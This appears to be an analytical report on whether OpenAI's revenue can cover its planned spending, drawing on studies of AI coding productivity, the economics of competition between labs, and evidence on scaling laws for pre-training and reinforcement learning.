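| 30 million | 100% | 50% | $11,700 | 9% |
| 36.5 million | 100% | 50% | $9,600 | 7% |
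| 30 million | 50% | 50% | $23,300 | 18% |
| 30 million | 50% | 40% | $29,200 | 22% |
| 30 million | 30% | 40% | $48,600 | 37% |
| 50 million | 50% | 70% | $10,000 | 8% |

The last row is the optimistic case. Agents might let many more people write software, and cheaper inference might raise OpenAI's margin to that of an ordinary software company. Even then, the average developer worldwide would have to spend $10,000 a year on AI, half of it with OpenAI. In the rows closest to today's market shares and margins, the required spending per developer is a fifth to a third or more of an American salary. Coding alone almost certainly can't pay for OpenAI's plan.

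### Adding office work, subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI always planned to have sources of revenue besides coding. About 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay for it. At $20 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year, which fits 张's estimate that consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of revenue in early 2026, when annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion. Brockman said in November that businesses had come to account for more than half of revenue. Advertising began in February and had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by August (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

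Two outside figures help estimate the size of the other markets. Microsoft has more than 400 million paid business seats for its Office software, which is a fair estimate of how many office workers have employers that already buy tools for them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $49 per daily user in 2024, nearly all from advertising. The following combination illustrates how revenue might add up to $350 billion, but it is not a forecast.

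| Product in 2030 | Assumption | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 million developers spend $5,000 a year each, 40% of it with OpenAI | $60 billion |
| Other office work | 400 million workers at $900 a year each, 40% of it with OpenAI | $144 billion |
| Consumer subscriptions | 200 million people at $20 a month | $48 billion |
| Advertising | 1.8 billion users at $49 a year | $88 billion |
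| **Total** | | **$340 billion** |

The $900 is $75 a month, slightly more than Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent on average in the third quarter. No single price in the table is outlandish, but everything has to go well at once. Every Office customer has to buy AI at that price, subscriptions have to quadruple, and advertising has to grow 88-fold while earning as much from a person who opens ChatGPT once a week as Meta earns from someone who opens Facebook daily. If office work and advertising each reached half their level in the table, the total would be $224 billion, close to the 60% growth case, in which OpenAI burns about $470 billion.

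Office work matters most and is the hardest to judge. An optimist would say that employers would pay many times more than $900 a year for an agent that can prepare accounts or run a marketing campaign, so OpenAI wouldn't need 400 million customers. A pessimist would say that employers will buy one from the cheapest seller. Forlini reports that Google's new Neon model is already taking market share, and CBINEWS reports that businesses are moving some tasks to inexpensive Chinese models.

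### Earlier estimates of the gap

Analysts have been estimating how much revenue AI spending requires since 2023. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published one of the best-known estimates, *AI's $600B Question*, in June 2024. He took Nvidia's expected annualized sales of $150 billion and doubled them, because chips are about half the cost of a data center. He then doubled the total again so that the companies renting the chips could earn a 50% margin. He concluded that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue to justify a year of chip purchases, and that even a generous estimate of its actual revenue fell $500 billion short.

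Three estimates followed in the autumn of 2025:

| Estimate | Who needs the money | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, June 2024 | AI industry | Revenue to pay back one year's chip purchases | $600 billion |
| Bain, September 2025 | AI industry | Annual revenue needed by 2030 | $2 trillion, with $800 billion missing |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | AI industry | Annual revenue for a 10% return on investment through 2030 | $650 billion |
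| HSBC, November 2025 | OpenAI | New funding needed by 2030 | $207 billion |

Estimates of the required revenue from the consulting firm Bain and the bank JPMorgan differ by a factor of three, mostly because they measure different things. Bain started from about $500 billion of investment a year and estimated how much revenue companies normally need to sustain that. JPMorgan calculated only the revenue needed for a 10% return, which it equated to about $35 a month from every iPhone user, indefinitely. HSBC, another bank, looked at OpenAI alone. It assumed that about 44% of the world's adults outside China would use OpenAI's products by 2030, and still found a shortfall of $207 billion.

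OpenAI's July projection of $278 billion is more recent than HSBC's estimate that it needed $207 billion in funding, but the two are not quite comparable. HSBC had already subtracted money that OpenAI could draw on, while OpenAI's figure covers all the cash it expects to burn. If investors have paid in full the $122 billion they promised by March and the $11 billion from the autumn, OpenAI has since received most of the $207 billion. But its spending plans have also grown, and it still needs about $100 billion.

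Cahn's method can still be applied to the whole industry with 2026 figures. The IEA expects the world's data centers to grow by about 75 gigawatts by 2030. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $640 billion a year. Doubling the cost to allow for the seller's margin gives a required revenue of about $1.3 trillion a year, which is between JPMorgan's figure and Bain's. Some of the new data centers won't be used for AI, so the true requirement is lower.

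Revenue has grown faster than the sceptics of 2024 expected. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn revenue at a rate of nearly $120 billion a year, more than Cahn's generous estimate for the whole industry. But the gap has kept growing, as he predicted, because each increase in sales has encouraged the labs to order more chips.

### The AGI wager

OpenAI's investors may not need its products to cover everything. If AGI would be worth enough, they can accept a loss on the products as the price of a chance at it. Let *S* be the shortfall, meaning the money investors put in minus what the business would be worth to them without AGI. Let *V* be the extra profit OpenAI would capture from AGI, in today's money, and *p* the probability that it gets there. The bet is worth taking if:

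*p* × *V* > *S*

If investors put in $470 billion, as in the 60% growth case, and the product business turns out to be worth $270 billion, then *S* is $200 billion. If AGI would earn its sellers $10 trillion and OpenAI captured a tenth of that, *V* would be $1 trillion. The bet would then make sense at any probability of reaching AGI above 20%, and many people in the field would accept those odds.

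The result depends heavily on the assumption that OpenAI keeps a tenth of the profit. If competition left it with 2%, *V* would be $200 billion and AGI would have to be certain just for investors to break even. If OpenAI kept its tenth but the $1 trillion arrived in ten years, and investors wanted 10% a year, it would be worth $386 billion today and *p* would have to exceed 52%. *p* is the chance that OpenAI builds AGI before its money runs out, which is lower than the chance that somebody eventually builds it.

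Competition makes it doubtful that OpenAI would capture a large share of AGI's value, because customers pay extra for a product only to the extent that it is better than the next best. If Anthropic and Google had systems nearly as good as OpenAI's a few months later, OpenAI could charge a high price only for those months. Most of the value would then go to the people and companies using AGI, as most of the value of electricity went to its users. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that this is already happening with today's models. OpenAI used to warn its investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

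Two things could raise OpenAI's share. If chips stay scarce, the few companies that control most of them could charge high prices even for similar products, as landlords do in a crowded city. And if AGI could improve itself, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, which could raise OpenAI's share enormously.

Lenders have no reason to fund OpenAI's pursuit of AGI. Someone who lends to the company at 8% earns the same return whether it builds AGI or merely survives, but could lose nearly everything if it fails. OpenAI hopes to borrow more, but Dina reports that it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Most of the money for AGI will therefore have to come from shareholders.

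## What coding assistance is worth to those who buy it

OpenAI and Anthropic can collect thousands of dollars a year for each developer only if employers get more than that back. Programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong, so researchers have run randomized trials and studied company records. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to a nearly 50% increase in output, partly because the tools improved quickly between studies.

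### METR's two trials

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

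METR chose at random which tasks allowed AI, so the slowdown can't be due to developers saving AI for their hardest tasks. But these developers knew their code very well, which left AI less to contribute, and the tools are now obsolete. The 39-percentage-point gap between the developers' estimate of how AI affected their speed and METR's measurement is probably a more lasting result than the slowdown.

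METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part, since they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers ran several agents at once and found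 it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

The refusals suggest that developers value these tools highly. But the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but isn't important to the project. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect the public work of two people who claimed gains of tenfold or more, and concluded that both had overstated them.

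### Results from companies

The largest randomized evidence is older and more favorable. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each gave a random group of developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, access raised completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%.

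The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* reports that the rollouts took place in 2022 and 2023 and that less experienced developers gained more. That fits METR's finding that experts working on familiar code gained little or nothing. But a tool that completes lines of code is very different from an agent that can write and test a whole feature.

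The best studies of agents come from 2026, and none of them is randomized. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) counted the pull requests merged by Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code, usually merged after a colleague has reviewed it. Adopters merged 24% more than a statistical model predicted from the output of engineers who used neither tool, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain lasted through the four months of the study and came on top of any benefit from the older Copilot, which Microsoft's engineers already had.

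Adopters chose to use the tools, so something else about them may have changed at the same time. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect. They also found that GitHub's Copilot CLI raised output about twice as much as Claude Code did. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs all three researchers, so that comparison needs independent confirmation.

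*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Part of that increase occurred among all developers at the same time, whether or not they used AI. The study therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months, and estimated a gain of 46%.

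The gain started at about 12% and grew as developers used AI more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But very productive people may simply use AI more. Two stricter statistical methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company also set no limit on AI spending, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

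| Study | Tools | Design | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion, 2022–2023 | Random access for developers | 26% more tasks completed |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor and chat models, early 2025 | Random access for each task | 19% more time per task |
| METR's second trial | Tools of late 2025 | Random access for each task | 4% to 18% less time per task |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Comparison with non-users | 24% more merged pull requests |
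| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, to April 2026 | Before and after adoption | 46% more pull requests |

The age of the code may explain some of the differences. At He's company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial used only mature projects.

### Why more code can be worth less than it seems

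Programmers also have to work out what to build, review each other's changes, test them and fix what breaks. Dubach (2026) estimates in a blog post that writing code takes up 25–35% of software development. If coding is a fraction *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If coding takes 30% of a team's time (*f* = 30%) and an assistant doubles coding speed (*s* = 2), the team delivers about 18% more. Even if coding took no time, the team would deliver only 43% more. If review used to take 20% of the team's time and now takes 50% longer because there is more code to read, the 18% gain shrinks to about 5%.

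The formula underestimates the benefit of agents if they also help with the other steps, and they often do. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) surveyed employees of JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In 89% of the evaluations of a coding agent by technical workers, the worker had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning.

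But review has clearly become a bottleneck. At He's company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company let software do much of the checking. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. *Balancing AI tensions*, from the software delivery research program DORA, describes the same shift and quotes a developer who reported spending less time writing code but more time "babysitting the AI".

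The analytics company Faros has a much larger dataset, covering 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams over two years. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* found that developers completed 34% more tasks with high AI adoption than with low adoption, but bugs per developer were 54% higher and the median review took about five times as long. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* adds that tasks spent 82% more time waiting for somebody to work on them.

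The bug count is less alarming than it looks, because bugs per completed task rose by only about 15% (1.54 ÷ 1.34). Tasks that involved code more than tripled, so bugs per coding task fell by half. Production incidents per pull request also more than tripled, which is harder to explain away. But heavy users of AI may differ from other teams in ways that cause incidents, and Faros sells software for managing these problems.

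Other evidence on quality is more favorable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 37,623 pull requests from five commercial coding agents and comparable human programmers over 90 days of maintenance. The agents' code had fewer patterns that suggest security weaknesses than the human code, and none of the five agents created more maintenance work per line. The differences between agents were larger. Programmers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as changes by people, but those by a rival agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often. At He's company, the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat.

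Total maintenance can grow even if maintenance per line stays the same, because AI produces more lines. The median pull request at He's company grew from 35 lines to 61. Ninety days is also a short time to judge software that a company may keep for a decade. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed programmers' understanding. AI-written code doesn't seem to be much worse on average, but companies have to take more time to review it and may later spend more on maintaining code that nobody understands well.

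### One firm's decision

Consider an American company that pays a developer the median salary of $133,000, or about $11,080 a month. He and colleagues report that spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, twenty times the level of July 2025. The company comes out ahead if the time saved is worth more than the tool costs:

monthly gain = salary × share of time saved − cost of the tool

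Results from studies that measure output first need to be converted into time saved. A developer who produces 46% more in the same time needs 32% less time for the same work (1 − 1/1.46).

| Evidence | Time saved | Value per month | Gain after paying $856 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, main estimate | 32% | $3,490 | $2,640 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 19% | $2,150 | $1,290 |
| He and colleagues, lowest estimate | 12% | $1,370 | $510 |
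| METR's second trial, new recruits | 4% | $440 | −$410 |

The company breaks even if the developer saves 7.7% of working time, or about three hours in a 40-hour week. The JetBrains employees reported saving a median of 10 hours, but METR's first trial is a reason not to rely on such reports. The employees also reported losing an average of 1.6 hours a week to material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. That loss is worth about $440 a month, almost all of the gain in the third row.

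At American salaries, the tool probably pays for itself. The calculation leaves out benefits and office costs, which make a developer's time more valuable, but it assumes that the company has a good use for the time saved. For a company that pays developers $30,000 a year, however, $856 a month is 34% of salary, slightly more than the highest estimate of the time saved. Developers in poorer countries will therefore have to use AI more sparingly or choose cheaper models, which will make it harder for OpenAI to reach the global revenue it needs.

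A coding tool can also be worth buying even if doubling the spending on it isn't worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues compared the token use of 404 JetBrains engineers with their commits, the changes they saved to the company's code. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits.

If the extra tokens caused the extra commits, raising spending from $856 to $1,712 a month would save another 9% of the developer's time. That time is worth about $1,000, slightly more than the extra $856 it would cost. Doubling spending again would cost another $1,712 for roughly the same benefit, so it would lose money. These figures are very uncertain, because the statistical range for the 10% estimate runs from about 2% to 25%, and commits leave out research and planning. But Anthropic's heaviest corporate users of Claude Code already spend up to $1,500 a month,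 so some may be near the point where spending more would lose money.

Some companies have encouraged token use for its own sake. Agarwal and colleagues cite reports that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets and that Meta employees competed on a dashboard to be the top user until the press found out. Uber's chief operating officer said the link between token spending and finished features "is not there yet". The labs could lose such revenue quickly once finance departments look more closely at this spending.

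### How much of the value the labs keep

If the tool saves a company $3,490 a month and costs $856, the lab collects about a quarter of the value. At a 50% gross margin, the lab spends half of the $856 on running the model and has $428, or 12% of the value, left for research, staff and profit.

Competition determines whether it can keep even that much. A customer compares the best tool with the next best, so:

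highest price = value of the best tool − (value of the rival tool − rival's price)

Suppose the best tool saves a customer $3,490 a month, while a rival tool saves 10% less, or about $3,140, and costs $300. The customer would come out $2,840 ahead with the rival, so the best tool's maker can charge at most $650. If the rival cuts its price to $100, that limit falls to $450, even though the best tool is as useful as before.

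Switching seems easy. When a new frontier model came out during the JetBrains study, it accounted for 45% of the engineers' token spending within two weeks. He's company introduced Claude Code around the middle of 2025 and had dropped Cursor by February 2026. Soon after April 2026, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose Claude Code within about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Microsoft has an obvious reason to prefer its own product, but its decision shows that even a very large customer can leave quickly.

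Prices have already fallen a lot. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 cost at least $5 per million tokens, according to a Fortune article that Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote. By Anthropic's figures, moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would reduce an $856 bill to about $510. OpenAI's 80% price cut in July on one version of GPT-5.6 would reduce the same $856 bill to $171. Willison found that individuals with subscriptions pay far less than companies for the same use.

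Open-weight models keep pushing prices down. Any company with suitable hardware can run one and sell access without having paid for its training, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of the computing. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge a large premium only for work that the open models can't yet do well. Epoch AI's estimates implied that GPT-5 needed about seven months of sales to cover its research costs. If an open-weight model catches up sooner, a lab may have to cut its prices before it has earned the money back.

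The labs' best argument for charging high prices is that developers' salaries are much larger than software bills. Each percentage point of an American developer's time is worth about $111 a month, so an employer could reasonably pay about $330 more a month for a model that saves three points more than a cheaper one. Programmers also undid some agents' changes much more often than others', which gives buyers another reason to pay for quality. These reasons support high prices for whichever model is best at difficult work, but not for routine coding that several models do equally well. Customers will probably keep most of the value, and AI could transform software development without earning the labs enough to cover their commitments.

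### Output per hour in the American economy

Growth in US output per hour looks ordinary over the past year, although large gains in software might be expected to appear in national statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated growth at 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4% on 8 December. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

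National productivity growth could look ordinary even if programmers had become much more productive. If software development accounted for 2% of the economy's output and every developer became 20% more productive within a year, national productivity growth would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, barely more than the 0.3-point revision in December. Statisticians also value much of the software that companies write for themselves by what it cost to produce, so a program written in half the time may count as less output.

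Productivity statistics can't separate the effect of AI from that of other investment or of changes in which industries are growing. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the year, output per hour rose 5% at nonfinancial corporations and fell slightly in manufacturing.

So the national figures neither confirm nor refute a gain of 24% or 46% among programmers. They do count against the claim that AI made American workers as a whole 10% more productive in the past year, because output per hour would then almost certainly have grown by far more than 2.4%.

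## Whether more compute still makes language models more capable

If customers keep most of the value of today's coding tools, OpenAI needs much better models to justify its spending, and it expects more compute to produce them. That expectation comes from scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase its size, training text and compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the relationship as a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A lab could therefore train some small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a far larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

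In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a compute budget. They concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, while Kaplan's group had favored larger models. Later researchers traced the disagreement partly to which parameters each group counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested DeepMind's advice and confirmed it.

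### What it costs to halve the error

Hoffmann's group fitted this formula to its results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average prediction error on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little text. These two terms make up the reducible error. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from experiments.

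In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the DeepMind group's estimates by reading the errors of about 240 models off the colors in a published chart. They found that the group's fitting program had stopped too early and calculated better values.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. To halve both reducible terms, a developer needs 2^(1/α) times as many parameters and 2^(1/β) times as many tokens, and compute grows by the product of the two:

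| Fit | α | β | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | × 7.7 | × 11.4 | × 88 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | × 7.3 | × 6.7 | × 49 |

The corrected figure is still rough. Moving both exponents by one standard error changes it to anything from about 40 to 61.

DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected fit, its error was 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. With 49 times the compute, a developer could train a model of about 510 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens, which would halve the reducible error (the last two terms) and bring the total down to 1.90. The typical probability the model gives to the right next token would rise from 13.9% to 15.0%. Halving the reducible error again would take another 49-fold increase, to about 2,400 times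 the original compute.

### Why predicting better is not the same as doing more

Forty-nine times the compute yields only one percentage point of improvement, but small changes in reliability can matter a great deal in long tasks. By the formula used for the Tower of Hanoi, raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 61%. But a model may also get better at predicting names or punctuation without becoming more useful. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the error measures how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it solves a task.

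OpenAI and Anthropic recently made it possible to compare the two. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the prediction errors of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that labs use them to agree on limits. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures on 4 December.

The scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on a single scale, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method.

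| Model | Prediction error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
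| Anthropic, unreleased (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each lab measures prediction error on its own data and in its own units, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict better. Within each lab, the models with the lowest errors have the highest scores. But GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same error, and their scores are 22 points apart because OpenAI gave o3 far more reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that prediction error gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Customers may not judge models by either error or scores, since GPT-6.2 has the lowest error of any model OpenAI has released and sales stayed flat.

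### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after an unusually large pre-training run. Its developers thought of pre-training as compression and reasoned that a model that predicts new text well must have found some structure in the world. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, they therefore expected even small reductions in error to change what the model could do.

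The larger run helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. But o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored 5.5 points more than GPT-4.5, although its predictions were no better than GPT-4o's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused instead on training a smaller model further after pre-training. GPT-4.5 is therefore weak evidence that scaling had stopped working, and better evidence that in 2025 OpenAI could gain more by using an extra chip for something other than pre-training.

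### How far reinforcement learning goes

Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as the one for pre-training. The largest public attempt to find one is by Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that results follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and then it levels off below a ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, explains the formula. With some of the symbols changed, it is:

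P = P₀ + (M − P₀) ÷ (1 + (H/C)^k)

P is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, P₀ is the share it solved at the start, and M is the highest share it can reach. H is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with H equal to 10,000 GPU-hours and k equal to 1. It solves 40% of the problems after 10,000 hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million, so the last 900,000 hours add less than four percentage points.

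But the ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve depends on the model. Khatri's larger model matched and then passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting the models write longer answers also raised the ceiling, although they learned more slowly at first. A lab whose gains from reinforcement learning have leveled off can therefore raise the ceiling by building a better pre-trained model. The experiments used fairly small models, so the exact curves may not apply to GPT-6 or Claude.

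Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. A model learns something from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning a whole attempt may earn a single score, as Karpathy also complained. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the average attempt gives about a hundredth of a bit.

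Inefficient training could still be worth paying for, so Ord also looked at results. Reasoning models can use compute in two ways, by training longer or by writing more steps before they answer. Ord's preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute brings about the same gain as 100 times more reasoning. In *How well does RL scale* he extends this to a whole generation of models:

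1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute.
2. Earlier studies suggest that about 1,000 times more compute at inference brings a similar gain.
3. Reinforcement learning needs about twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more compute.

Labs could afford the early increases in compute because they had started from almost nothing. Ord expects that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning instead, which would reduce OpenAI's margins by making every answer cost more.

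Ord's argument about information doesn't establish that progress will slow down. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training for the same gain, each further tenfold increase in compute could still help as much as the last. Progress slows only if the training becomes less efficient as it goes on, and Ord bases that claim on his estimates from OpenAI's charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data on this as limited.

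Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, after two or three years, a hundred times as much reasoning would cost no more than the original amount did. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* also disputes that labs' progress has come mainly from ever longer reasoning. These replies weaken Ord's point about cost more than his point about reinforcement learning, though a lab that wants the newest abilities this year must still pay current prices.

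### What changed in 2026

After GPT-4.5, pre-training at OpenAI seemed to have stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so most of the company's progress between them came from training after pre-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached an error of 0.732 by November.

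The curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more compute, because OpenAI plotted the errors against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. The scaling formula can't settle the question either, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the lowest possible error on its test data. With the corrected exponents, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2's 0.761 would take less than 3 times the compute if that minimum were zero, and about 35 times if it were 0.6.

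One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast decline should end when the backlog is used up. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that the test data were limited. Anthropic's errors also began to fall faster in 2026, on different data, so measurement problems at OpenAI are unlikely to be the full explanation.

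Improvement in abilities did not speed up as much as improvement in prediction. METR found no similar acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores in 2026, according to 机器之心. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds an earlier acceleration, with the best score rising almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that each lab gets one such speed-up when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025.

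Reinforcement learning may also have improved models mainly on the tasks they were trained on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs have not concentrated on that setup.

These results suggest that pre-training and reinforcement learning depend on each other. Reinforcement learning made the pre-trained models of 2024 much more capable, and the labs then went back to improving the pre-trained models themselves, a step Khatri's results support. OpenAI credits *GPT-6 Astra* to large efforts in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

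### The supply of text

Larger models need more text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Halving Chinchilla's reducible error would take 9.3 trillion tokens, which are available, since LeCun estimates that the largest models train on 20–30 trillion. Halving it again would take about 62 trillion. With only 30 trillion tokens, each used once, even an infinitely large model would still have about 0.025 of reducible error, a sixth of Chinchilla's. Models can therefore still improve with existing text, but developers would have to pay for enormous models.

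Labs can stretch the supply of text by repeating it, by adding images and video, or by training on synthetic data, which is written by models. For example, a model can attempt thousands of programming problems, and software can select the solutions that pass their tests for use as training text. In fields where answers are hard to check, a model may learn the mistakes of the model that wrote the data. Kaplan lists synthetic data among the main uses of a lab's compute, so labs that use it to make up for a shortage of text have another reason to buy chips.

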